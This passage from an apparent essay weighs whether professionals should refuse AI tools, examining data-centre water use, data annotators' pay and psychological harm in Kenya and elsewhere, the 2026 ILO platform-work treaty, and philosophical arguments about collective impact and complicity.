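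Much of the disagreement over indirect water use is about how to count evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. The water evaporates whether or not anyone uses the electricity, and many reservoirs also supply farms or control floods. Masanet shows that an American hydropower plant "consumes" 84 litres per kWh if analysts attribute all the evaporation to electricity. The figure is 4.32 if they subtract the evaporation that occurred before the dam existed and divide the rest equally among the reservoir's uses. Guidi and Dominici use 8 litres, and when they set it to zero, their national total falls from 300 to 202 billion litres. Zero is the more sensible figure for someone deciding whether to send a prompt, because one more prompt doesn't increase evaporation from a reservoir.

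Forecasts vary even more. Masanet combined the assumptions in published studies and got estimates of American data centres' water use in 2030 that differed roughly 24-fold. Estimates of on-site consumption alone ranged from 66 billion to 1.5 trillion litres.

Even the high estimates of AI's water use are small compared with farming's. Agriculture consumes at least 2,500 trillion litres a year, according to Pinheiro Privette, so the top of de Vries-Gao's range for AI is about 0.03% of that. But AI's water use could still strain the supply of a town with one reservoir.

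### Where the water comes from

Water is much harder to move over long distances than electricity. As Ren told Vermont legislators in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (2026), there is no "national reservoir" for data centres to draw on, and they mostly take drinking water from municipal systems.

Guidi and Dominici of Harvard mapped the direct water use (for cooling) and indirect use (for generating electricity) of 472 large American data centres. Of the 300 billion litres they counted, 74 billion were direct and 226 billion indirect. The cooling problem is worst in dry river basins in the West and the south-central states. Indirect use is concentrated in a few grid regions, often in the East, where fossil-fuel plants supply much of the power, and three of the study's 24 grid regions account for 59% of it. A town council can influence how a data centre cools its machines, but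 only utilities, regulators and large electricity buyers can do much about the power stations.

Guidi and Dominici applied the same water efficiency to every site on the cooling map, so it shows only where data-centre capacity overlaps with dry land. In practice, on-site consumption ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 litres per kWh of computing among the five largest operators that Han and colleagues examined.

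Yet more than two thirds of new American data centres since 2022 were in areas where demand for water exceeds supply, according to Bloomberg findings reported by CASW. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites an estimate that the West and Southwest have roughly 20% of American servers but account for around 70% of the industry's water footprint when researchers weight each litre by local scarcity.

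Yearly totals also don't show how much water data centres need on the hottest days. Han and colleagues found that a data centre's peak daily use is often six times its average, and sometimes more than ten times. Water companies have to build pipes and treatment plants for that peak. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons (23 million litres) a day, and a water authority representative replied, "we just don't have the water". One new data centre uses closed-loop liquid cooling but has still reserved 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in hot weather. It may not be able to run at full capacity until that supply is ready in 2031.

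In The Dalles, Oregon, a Google data centre withdrew about 1.3 billion litres in 2021, or 29% of the city's water demand. Google committed $28.5 million to upgrading the city's water system. Such payments can improve a town's pipes without adding to its water supply, and developing a new source can take twenty years.

### What companies do not disclose

A user can't find out whether a prompt draws on a water-stressed basin. De Vries-Gao checked the environmental reporting of 11 large buyers of AI hardware and found that none gave separate figures for AI. Only Meta reported indirect water use, at 3.92 litres per kWh, and only Google reported direct water use for individual data centres. ByteDance and CoreWeave published no environmental reports.

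Some operators may not have the figures to publish. In a 2021 survey cited by Pinheiro Privette, only 51% of operators tracked their water use, and 10% did so at every site. Even good annual figures would not show the summer peaks, so Han and colleagues want companies to report peak use as well.

### Whether efficiency is the right target

Sameer Shah, who teaches sustainability, argues in *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring* (Water Alternatives, October 2026) that researchers and companies pay too much attention to how much water data centres use. He says studies of water consumption can make opposition look like a technical problem that better cooling would solve. Companies then use efficient cooling to defend new projects, and could use it to justify building faster. People who oppose a data centre over water may also be worried about inequality, public health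 or unwanted change in their community, and cooling that uses less water doesn't address those concerns.

Shah offers no evidence that opposition stays the same when a project uses less water, and in a place like Newton County the amount is plainly part of the problem. His argument is more persuasive when applied to people who refuse AI tools. Many of them object to the industry's expansion or its power, so correcting the bottle figure would not change their conclusion, but they should give those reasons instead of citing the figure.

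### What remains of the water objection

On any current estimate, the lecturer's own water use is too small to justify refusing chatbots. Teachers who cut back after reading about water may well have seen the bottle claim, which news outlets were still repeating in early 2026. Heavy users of agents use more water, but a few thousand litres a year is still modest. Cutting unnecessary agent work would reduce both water use and carbon emissions.

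The local objection still holds after the correction, because it never depended on the per-prompt figure. A company that takes scarce drinking water from a dry town can harm it even if each answer uses five drops. But the objection applies to particular sites and suppliers, and users rarely know which site answers them. Ren calls AI's growing water use "definitely concerning" but has also written, as quoted in Fortune's *How much water does AI use*, that AI has not yet "tangibly taken away our most essential natural water resources". For people who want to prevent that, giving up chatbots is less precise than opposing a permit in a water-stressed basin, or pressing the local water authority to publish a data centre's peak demand before it agrees to supply the site.

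## Working conditions in data annotation, and whether refusal helps the workers

AI companies buy annotation mainly while they build or update a model, so the work doesn't grow with every prompt as electricity and water use do. The labour objection therefore depends on how companies and their contractors treat data workers rather than on how many prompts a user sends. Anyone who refuses AI to help those workers also needs a reason to think that refusing would help.

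### What data workers do

Much annotation is dull. Workers draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs used to train self-driving cars, or read two chatbot answers to the same question and mark the better one. Others write example answers for a chatbot to imitate. The most disturbing work is filtering, in which people read or watch violent and sexual material so that software can learn to recognise it.

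In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for *TIME* magazine, Perrigo (2023) describes how OpenAI built the filter for ChatGPT. From November 2021 the company sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Sama's workers labelled the passages, and OpenAI used the labelled examples to train the filter, which could check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and help remove similar text from the training data of later models.

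In early 2026, Sama employees were labelling video from Meta's smart glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret what the wearer sees. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*, the footage included people having sex, using the toilet and handling bank details. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography. Asia then went on to a second job, in which he played AI sex bots in conversations with real people while an algorithm assigned his personas.

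### How work passes from AI company to worker

AI companies often rely on other companies to hire data annotators. Some contract with an outsourcing firm such as Sama, whose employees work on the client's project. Others use a platform such as Remotasks or Outlier, both part of the American company Scale AI. These platforms take people on as independent contractors and pay them by the task.

*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. It cites a March 2026 report by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit research centre, which found almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon also lets its cloud customers hire annotators through recommended vendors, and SOMO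 found no sign that anyone screens those vendors for working conditions.

OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Those are real costs, so the gap isn't all profit. Still, a client can't assume that a respectable contract rate means good pay for the workers.

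Responsibility is diluted in the same way. OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for managing pay and mental health care. In 2026 Meta said that Sama was the employer, and Sama said it had complied with Kenyan law. Yet Meta controlled much of the working day of a night-shift worker whom Arends calls Grace. She did all her labelling in Meta's software, and Meta's tracking system recorded her productivity and her bathroom breaks.

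Kings Korodi of Techworker Community Africa, a Nairobi advocacy group, thinks Kenyan officials are slow to protect workers because they hope to attract outsourcing investment.

### Pay

Perrigo reviewed payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen people on OpenAI's project. A junior labeller's basic salary was about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. After tax this came to at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 for someone who exceeded every target. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 and declined to say which jobs paid the most. Balaam cites these wages in his case for avoiding AI. The figures come from one project that ended in 2022, so they are weak evidence of what annotators earn now.

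A randomised trial gives a more favourable picture of Sama. David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training course. Vota (2026) summarises the results in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Applicants who received both the training and a referral to a job at Sama had monthly earnings 37% higher than a comparison group, and for women the gain was 60%. Unemployment was also 10 percentage points lower among those with a referral. Applicants who received only the training showed no gain after two and a half years, so the benefit came from access to the job. Random assignment makes this better evidence about earnings than any set of interviews, but earnings don't measure how the work affects people's health.

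According to Atkin and Schoar, workers at Sama's centre received about $301 a month including benefits, around two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. But a receptionist working 22 nine-hour shifts a month at the Nairobi minimum of $1.52 an hour would have earned the same amount. Even after more than a decade at Sama, Grace was earning about $230 a month before tax in 2026.

Conditions on platforms are harder to establish, because the workers are scattered and have no common employer. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, gave 16 online work platforms scores out of 10 for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its researchers read the contracts, asked managers for evidence and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025. They found evidence that most workers earned at least their local minimum wage at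 only four platforms, which mainly sell freelance services or translation. Of the platforms best known for small data tasks, Appen scored 3, Remotasks 2, Clickworker 1, and Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers both 0.

A low score doesn't prove bad practice, because it means only that Fairwork found no proof of good practice. The worker survey wasn't representative, so it can't be used to calculate an average wage. Still, a platform that paid everyone the minimum wage would have had a strong reason to show Fairwork the evidence.

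Unpaid time is a common complaint in recent disputes. In *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, Dzieza reports on a California class action against Surge AI, a labelling company. The suit accuses Surge of controlling its contractors so closely that they are really employees, and of not paying them for the long training and tests they must complete before a project starts. The same law firm had already brought a similar case against Scale AI. Surge works with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, according to the news agency AFP.

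Workers also complain of being underpaid or not paid at all. SOMO cites 2025 reporting in which Scale AI's workers in the Philippines, who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division, said they earned less than the legal minimum wage. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker on Outlier who reported receiving no pay at all, and the company wouldn't answer specific questions about such accusations. These reports don't establish how often workers go unpaid, but they do weaken the idea that bad conditions ended with the 2022 project in Nairobi.

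### Psychological harm

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. Three said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long. A labeller has about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70.

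The four workers also said that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, whereas Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time. In 2026, Grace told Arends that the on-site counsellors had lunch with top management. If so, workers might be reluctant to confide in them, even if Sama described the service accurately.

Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and could no longer be intimate with his wife. He eventually stopped working for AI companies. Content moderators in Nairobi, who remove the same kinds of material from Facebook and Instagram, report similar damage. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the moderators were still pressing Meta over it in November 2026.

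The Data Workers' Inquiry has gathered many more first-hand accounts and now covers nine countries on five continents. Miceli and Dinika write in *Data Workers' Inquiry* that they launched the project to understand a workforce that the industry keeps out of sight. The workers do the research themselves, each choosing the questions, the methods and the form of the results, which include podcasts, reports and animated films. Some remained anonymous.

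This method reveals problems that an outside researcher might not think to ask about, such as a payment service freezing people's earnings. It can't show what share of annotators suffer a particular harm, because people with a grievance are more likely to take part. Non-disclosure agreements may have the opposite effect by keeping people with serious complaints silent. The accounts are good evidence that filtering work can cause lasting injury and that support often fails, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks such as labelling traffic lights.

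### The move towards experts and AI-generated feedback

Early chatbots needed many people to judge whether a paragraph was polite or a picture contained a dog. Current models can do much of that work. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* that leading AI companies now want smaller groups of verified experts to test reasoning and safety. A chemist who can spot a mistake in a synthesis can charge far more than someone who sorts images.

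Developers who use one model to judge another's answers also need fewer people for routine comparisons. The remaining workers tend to get the cases the model can't judge. A professional who objects to poverty wages might think both changes are solving the problem.

They do so largely by hiring different people. Techsoma's *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* describes skilled Nigerians who can't get AI training work that should suit them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that some workers in poorer countries get around such barriers by renting an account from someone in Europe or the United States and splitting the wage with the owner. Because these workers use someone else's name, they have little chance of complaining if the owner keeps the money.

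The earlier, generalist annotators gain nothing from higher rates for experts, and may lose their jobs. Companies have already trained models on their work, so paying every future annotator well would not satisfy someone who objects to benefiting from the earlier exploitation. Someone who wants to help the workers may find that those most in need are no longer annotators.

### What the workers ask for

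The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organisation whose secretary general is Asia, campaigns for better pay, mental health services and benefits, and for an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its president, Joan Kinyua, thinks she would have had good pay and protection from harm if Meta had employed her directly. Unlike people who refuse AI tools, she wants a closer relationship with the AI company.

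Workers elsewhere have made similar demands. SOMO describes staff at the contractor GlobalLogic who worked on Google's Gemini models and lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers who provided AI training and other services to Meta through the contractor Covalen went on strike in Dublin. In 2019, Daniel Motaung tried to form a union among Sama's Facebook moderators. The letter dismissing him said he had put Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk, though Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. A contractor that depends on one large client has a strong motive to discourage organising.

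None of these groups demands that users give up AI. One speaker at a recent Data Labelers Association event in Nairobi called for a wider solidarity that includes the environment, which many refusers would welcome. But she was asking data workers to organise and broaden their struggle.

### The 2026 treaty on platform work

Workers' advocates have also turned to international law. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to EPLO (2026), an international organisation for public law. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes the convention as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work.

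The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it couldn't apply anywhere before the middle of 2027. Countries that ratify it must apply its rules to platforms operating and people working on their territory. Kenyan annotators would therefore benefit if Kenya ratified it, wherever the platform has its headquarters.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds included. The treaty defines a platform as a business that organises work through digital technology and automated decisions. Remotasks plainly fits this definition, but an outsourcing firm with salaried office staff might not, and its workers would then still depend on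 ordinary employment law.

The treaty requires governments to ensure that employees get at least the minimum wage, if there is one, but only to "give consideration" to the same protection for the self-employed. Most platform annotators work as contractors, so their minimum-wage protection depends largely on another article, which requires governments to make sure that platforms classify workers correctly according to the facts of the job. Classification is also the central issue in the California lawsuits. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)*, a legal analysis, points out that self-employed workers do get many of the treaty's other protections.

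Before the vote, *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, 2026) recommended five changes to the draft to help data workers. Kinyua was a co-author. The final text only partly meets these requests.

| What Salim Wagner and colleagues asked for | What the final text contains |
|---|---|
| An explicit mention of mental health and psychosocial risks | A duty to prevent accidents, diseases and other injuries to health, with no mention of mental health |
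| Limits on non-disclosure agreements that stop workers talking or organising | Freedom of association, but nothing on these agreements, and a duty to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information |
| Pay for training, waiting and preparation | Full and timely payment of whatever the law or the contract already makes due |
| Wider human review of rejected tasks, covering partly finished work and who owns it | Review on request when an automated decision withholds money due or closes an account, with "appropriate human involvement" |
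| Work histories that people can take from one platform to another | A general duty to encourage career and skills development |

Governments could read "injuries to health" to include trauma, and a court could count compulsory training as work. But neither is certain, and an annotator with post-traumatic stress disorder may have to argue for these interpretations country by country.

### What happened when companies withdrew work

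A boycott could affect data workers only through the companies that buy their work, so cases where those companies stopped buying are useful evidence. There have been at least four in Kenya since 2022.

Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories, which OpenAI attributed to a miscommunication. Four employees said their managers had instead cited an earlier *TIME* investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. The labellers no longer had to read about abuse, but some lost their jobs and most moved to lower-paid work without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content. Losing the bonus cut a junior labeller's pay before commission by 29%, to $170 a month. Sama told the workers it wanted to protect them from such material, and one recalled replying that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

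In January 2023 Sama announced it would stop all content moderation, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook. About 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs.

Remotasks left Kenya in 2024. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) describes the platform as popular with young unemployed Kenyans and people in low-paid jobs. Gold, a technology journalist, reports that Remotasks also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan. In December 2023 AirTM, the service that paid the workers, said it was investigating money earned through Remotasks. AirTM then froze the workers' accounts and returned the funds to Remotasks. On 9 March 2024 Remotasks permanently closed the workers' accounts on its own platform.

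Okinyi (2024) interviewed Kenyan workers affected by the closure of Remotasks for *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, a contribution to the Data Workers' Inquiry. One could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend, and another lost the savings she had set aside for her newborn baby. The workers had complained about unfair pay and poor support before the closure, but afterwards they demanded their money and better regulation. The Data Labelers Association has considered suing. Remotasks' parent company told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaches of its rules and had paid for every completed task. Under the new treaty, the workers could have asked for an explanation and a review of the account closures, but the treaty would not have kept the platform in Kenya.

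The most recent withdrawal came in 2026, after Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers in February what they had seen in footage from Meta's glasses. Grace says that Meta cleared the work queues that night and that managers then looked for whoever had talked. Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation on 31 March, according to the Kenyan news site HapaKenya (2026). Meta ended the contract, saying that Sama didn't meet its standards. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work and failed. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama was closing down by November and blamed lawsuits in a letter to its creditors.

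In all four cases, workers lost income at once and got no better terms. But none was a consumer boycott. The companies left for their own reasons and published no list of demands that would have brought them back if met. The work may also have moved elsewhere, since AI companies change suppliers quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI was phasing out Scale AI within days of Meta's investment in it. Labelling work that leaves Nairobi may go to someone in Manila, so the loss to Kenyan workers isn't necessarily a loss to data workers as a whole.

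Sama's end also complicates the case for lawsuits. Workers have a right to sue an employer that injured them, and the prospect of damages gives other contractors a reason to take more care. But a contractor can go out of business while its client stays in business. A claim against Meta, which set up much of the work and can afford to pay, would put pressure on the company better able to change how the work is done.

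### The dispute over sweatshops

Philosophers and economists have argued over much the same problem in clothing factories. Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher, and Benjamin Powell, an economist, defend sweatshops against calls to boycott or ban them. They argue that people who accept a badly paid job generally do so because their alternatives are worse. Even if the terms are unfair, an outsider who gets the job abolished leaves these workers worse off by removing their best option without providing a better one.

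Defenders also argue that hiring Kenyans on poor terms does them at least some good. It therefore seems odd to them that people accuse a company of exploitation for doing so, when hardly anyone blames a company that hires nobody in Kenya.

Jeremy Snyder, one of the critics, answers that employers take on a duty to the particular people who work for them. If those people can't meet their basic needs, the employer should give up some of its gain so that they can. A company with no Kenyan workers doesn't have that relationship, so it hasn't failed in the same duty. On this view, a deal can be exploitative even if it is voluntary and leaves both sides better off, if one side needs the job so badly that the other can keep nearly all the benefit.

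The randomised trial supports the defenders on earnings, since a referral to Sama left applicants better off. But their argument assumes that workers know what they are agreeing to. Labellers can't easily judge in advance how months of reading about abuse will affect them, especially if non-disclosure agreements stop earlier workers from describing the experience. The defence doesn't cover withheld wages, because workers accept a job expecting to be paid.

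Defenders also warn that forcing pay up will destroy jobs, but the sums in OpenAI's project were small. At $12.50 an hour, contracts worth $200,000 would buy 16,000 hours of work. An extra $2 an hour, passed on in full, would have cost $32,000 and at least doubled the labellers' take-home pay, before any tax on the increase. About a year after the project, OpenAI was reportedly in talks that would value it at $29 billion, so it would probably not have abandoned its filter over $32,000. Sama was in a weaker position, because a contractor that raises its prices alone can lose the client to one of hundreds of competitors. The client can afford to insist on higher pay, and a government can impose it on all the contractors in its country at once.

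Both sides can accept that ending the work is a poor way to help the people who do it. They disagree about whether the company wrongs its workers by paying so little. If Snyder is right, someone who refuses AI tools may have good reason not to want to benefit from the arrangement, even if refusing does nothing for the workers.

### Whether a boycott would help

If enough professionals cancelled their subscriptions for an AI company to notice, the company might spend less on new models and so buy less annotation. It might also lower its prices or look for cheaper contractors. A cancelled subscription gives it no particular reason to raise annotators' pay, because customers also leave over cost, accuracy, copyright or a rival's better product.

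Pressuring platforms to change, without taking work away from annotators, has had better results than refusal, at least in the platforms' written policies. Fairwork discusses its scores with the platforms before publishing them, and counted 56 changes to their policies between July 2023 and its 2025 report. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from 1 point to 8 after making 14 changes, and Appen reduced its unpaid assessments. Terawork now lets workers report clients who offer less than the local minimum wage. Fairwork estimates that the changes will affect around two million workers. It hasn't shown how much more those workers earn, and none of the 16 platforms earned the point for collective bargaining.

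Publicity about bad conditions is riskier for workers, because companies can escape embarrassment by leaving, which costs them less than improving the job. Within days of *TIME*'s article on the Facebook moderators, Sama's chief executive told colleagues that the firm was winding down its OpenAI work, and a Lufthansa subsidiary later stopped doing business with Sama. A campaign that asks a client to stay and pay more, or at least to give notice and severance pay if it leaves, would make it harder for the client to escape embarrassment by leaving.

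Refusal could support such a campaign if people attached a condition to it. A professional might tell a supplier that they will subscribe once it names its annotation contractors and shows that the workers earn a living wage and can speak freely. This would give the company a reason to comply. Many refusers couldn't honestly make that offer, because they also object to the environmental costs or to the use of other people's writing. They can still help data workers by donating to workers' organisations or pressing governments to ratify the treaty, neither of which depends on whether they use AI.

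## Whether one person's refusal makes a moral difference

The simplest objection to refusing AI tools is that it achieves nothing. If one scientist gives up chatbots, the data centre keeps running, the company hires the same annotators, and the scientist loses a useful tool. People raise the same objection to voting, giving up meat and driving less. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls this the problem of collective impact, which arises when enough people could prevent a harm by acting differently, but no one person's act seems to make a difference.

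Refusers who worry about the industry's total emissions might reply that each user is responsible for a share of them. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives a case in which counting shares goes wrong. Five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each is credited with five lives, the fifth rescuer should apparently stay with the group, even if he could leave and save someone else who will otherwise die. But he should leave, because the other four would still save all 25. Someone deciding whether to refuse AI likewise needs to know what refusing would change, which can't be worked out from their share of the total.

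### A small chance of a large effect

Kagan replies that supply often changes in steps, and that any purchase might trigger one. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Out of every 25 purchases, 24 have no effect and one leads the butcher to order another crate. A customer who can't tell which purchase is hers has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so her expected effect is one chicken. Peter Singer had made the same argument in 1980. He valued a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens as highly as the certainty of saving ten.

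Data centres also grow in steps. Someone who uses 3 kWh a day, about what Hausfather's agents used, draws an average of 125 watts (3,000 watt-hours divided by 24 hours). Suppose companies add a 100-megawatt block of capacity each time demand grows by that much. A block can serve 800,000 such users, so this user has a 1 in 800,000 chance of triggering a new one. The expected effect is 100 megawatts divided by 800,000, or 125 watts, which equals the user's own average draw. The size of the block doesn't change this result, because a smaller block is proportionally more likely to be triggered.

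The same calculation for a lecturer who sends twenty short prompts a working day gives an average of 0.16 watts and a chance of about 1 in 600 million. If the argument is sound, users should count the electricity they use as if their own demand had caused it, but for this lecturer the amount is still small.

### Slack in the system

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that Singer and Kagan ignore what people know about supply chains. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Richard's output changes in steps, but a customer who knows these facts has almost no chance of triggering a change. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero rather than one extra shirt. Budolfson thinks real supply chains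 have enough slack at every stage to produce the same result.

How much slack matters depends on how precisely anyone can forecast demand. Suppose an AI company adds 100 megawatts of capacity whenever demand passes 850, 950, 1,050 megawatts and so on. Forecast demand is 900 megawatts, halfway between two steps, and forecast errors follow a bell curve. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is 10 megawatts, the 125-watt user's expected effect falls to about 0.004 watts. It is about 22 watts if the typical error is 20 megawatts, and about 123 watts, almost the full amount, if it is 50 megawatts.

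Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, use this kind of uncertainty to answer Budolfson. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise only about 760,000 more, because higher prices would lead other people to buy less. Shoppers don't know to the nearest million how many chickens the country eats each year. Even if a shopper were 95% sure of the total to within 20 million, the expected effect of buying one chicken would be at least 0.68 more chickens raised.

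Waste alone doesn't weaken this reply, because a shop that always orders a thousand chickens more than it expects to sell still orders more when sales rise and fewer when they fall. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, add that shoppers don't know how close they are to the point where the shop changes its order, whereas voters can learn from polls that the local result is certain. AI users are in the shopper's position, since they don't know how much spare capacity a company has or when it will build more.

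Slack can also be a problem for groups. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that a large enough buffer could absorb the abstention of everyone willing to abstain. Suppose all 1,302 signatories of the educators' open letter had been using agents as heavily as Hausfather, and all gave them up. They would free about 160 kilowatts, less than 0.2% of a 100-megawatt block. If Budolfson is right about slack, their refusal could be as futile as one person's.

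### How AI services respond to one user

The electricity used to run a model probably tracks individual use more closely than anything else the company buys, because a grid must balance generation and demand from moment to moment and can't set a surplus aside as a supermarket can. Budolfson thinks that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much electricity power stations generate, because the change is too small for them to measure. But operators respond to the sum of many such changes, and nobody has a reason to think that their own is left out of it.

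A person who refuses AI tools may still save less electricity than the average figure per prompt suggests. Servers process requests in batches, so removing one request from a half-full batch saves less than that request's share. While chips are scarce, a company may also use the freed capacity to serve someone else or to train its next model. In that case, refusing redirects the company's computing more than it reduces it.

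Using an AI tool less, or giving it up, can affect the company's income and its computing differently. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee and halves their use reduces the company's computing but not its income. If they cancel, the company loses the whole fee, since there is no grocer or wholesaler to absorb the loss. But the company is better off without a heavy user whose computing costs more than the fee. Free users also cost money to serve, and advertising may not cover it, so giving up a free chatbot could leave the company slightly richer, though with one fewer user to report to investors.

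Many professionals use AI through a licence bought by their employer. A lecturer who ignores the university's chatbot changes nothing until the contract comes up for renewal, when managers may check how many people use it. If they buy licences in blocks of 500, the lecturer has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of causing them to buy one block fewer. That is much higher than the chance of preventing a data centre from being built, though a block of licences is far smaller. If the university pays a fixed price for the whole campus, one person's refusal may not change the bill.

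Individual users probably have the least influence on decisions to build data centres. McMullen and Halteman expect farming to respond to small changes in demand because farms operate on thin margins, and the weakest close when prices fall. AI companies with rich investors can keep building at a loss for years, based on forecasts of demand for models that don't exist yet. Those forecasts must eventually reflect what people use and pay for, so refusing still has some expected effect. But we can infer little about AI from the figure of 0.76 for chickens. A reasonable guess is that refusing saves somewhat less electricity than the user would have consumed, and has a smaller and much less certain effect on construction.

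### Whether a tiny effect on the climate matters

Some philosophers deny that anyone has a duty to avoid such small emissions. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers someone who drives a gas-guzzling car for fun on a sunny Sunday. He finds that none of the moral principles he examines gives individuals a duty to cut their emissions. He argues that storms and droughts do the harm, and that nobody can trace one to a single drive. He still accepts that it may be morally better not to drive wastefully, and that people who avoid doing so deserve praise.

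In *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, Avram Hiller defends the opposite view. The philosopher John Nolt estimates that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people. From this, Hiller calculates that each kilogram of CO2 causes an expected 0.43 hours of serious harm to someone. A 25-mile drive emits about 14 kg and so causes about six hours of expected harm, which he compares to ruining someone's afternoon.

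At Hiller's rate, Hausfather's 370 kg a year would cause about 160 hours of harm, and the lecturer's half a kilogram about 13 minutes. Nolt's estimate is rough, and changing it would change both results, but Hausfather's would still be several hundred times the lecturer's. Thirteen minutes of harm is a reason not to use a chatbot needlessly, but a weak one if the chatbot gives the lecturer several more hours a year to spend on students.

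A single drive may make no difference to the climate even if it pushes emissions past a dangerous threshold. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses Budolfson's argument that other people's emissions would have passed the threshold a moment later anyway. She finds one exception, which is that global emissions might peak exactly at a threshold and then fall, in which case every drive would have mattered. She thinks the chance of this is extremely small, and that the expected harm may be too small to outweigh the pleasure of a drive. But a tiny chance of a very large harm isn't automatically negligible, so this doesn't settle the matter in Sinnott-Armstrong's favour.

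Hiller also concedes that people who judge acts only by their consequences should care much more about giving to relief organisations than about cutting their own emissions, because donations prevent far more suffering. By that standard, a heavy user of AI who donates some of the money it helps them earn could do more good than someone who abstains.

### Taking part in a wrong without affecting it

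Many refusers would say that these calculations are irrelevant, because they object to taking part in exploitation whatever difference it makes. Christopher Kutz develops a theory of this kind in *Complicity* (2000). According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz challenges the common assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled it. Kutz bases accountability on participatory intentions, which are intentions to do one's part in something a group does together. On this view, one of a thousand airmen who destroy a city shares responsibility for its destruction, even if the other 999 would have destroyed it just as thoroughly.

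This theory fits an engineer at an AI company better than it fits a user. The engineer means to help build the model, whereas the user wants help with an email and has no intention of underpaying anyone. Kutz distinguishes harm that a group brings about together from helping someone else do wrong without intending it, and from environmental damage by people who aren't acting together. Paying for a chatbot is more like the unintended help, and the emissions from using it are more like the environmental damage.

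Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. In their view, people are more to blame if the wrong is worse, they contribute more knowingly and freely, their contribution matters more, and they share the wrongdoer's purpose. A lecturer with a free account is therefore less complicit than a manager who signs a contract for the whole campus. By the same reasoning, users who have read about data workers' conditions are more complicit than those who haven't, although both groups' prompts have the same effect on the workers.

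Budolfson thinks the no-difference objection also counts against arguments based on complicity. If buying one chicken doesn't change a farm's revenue, it doesn't benefit the farm, so it is hard to see how the buyer supports what the farm does. This reasoning is less convincing for an AI subscription, because the company receives the fee directly, but more convincing for a free account that costs the company money.

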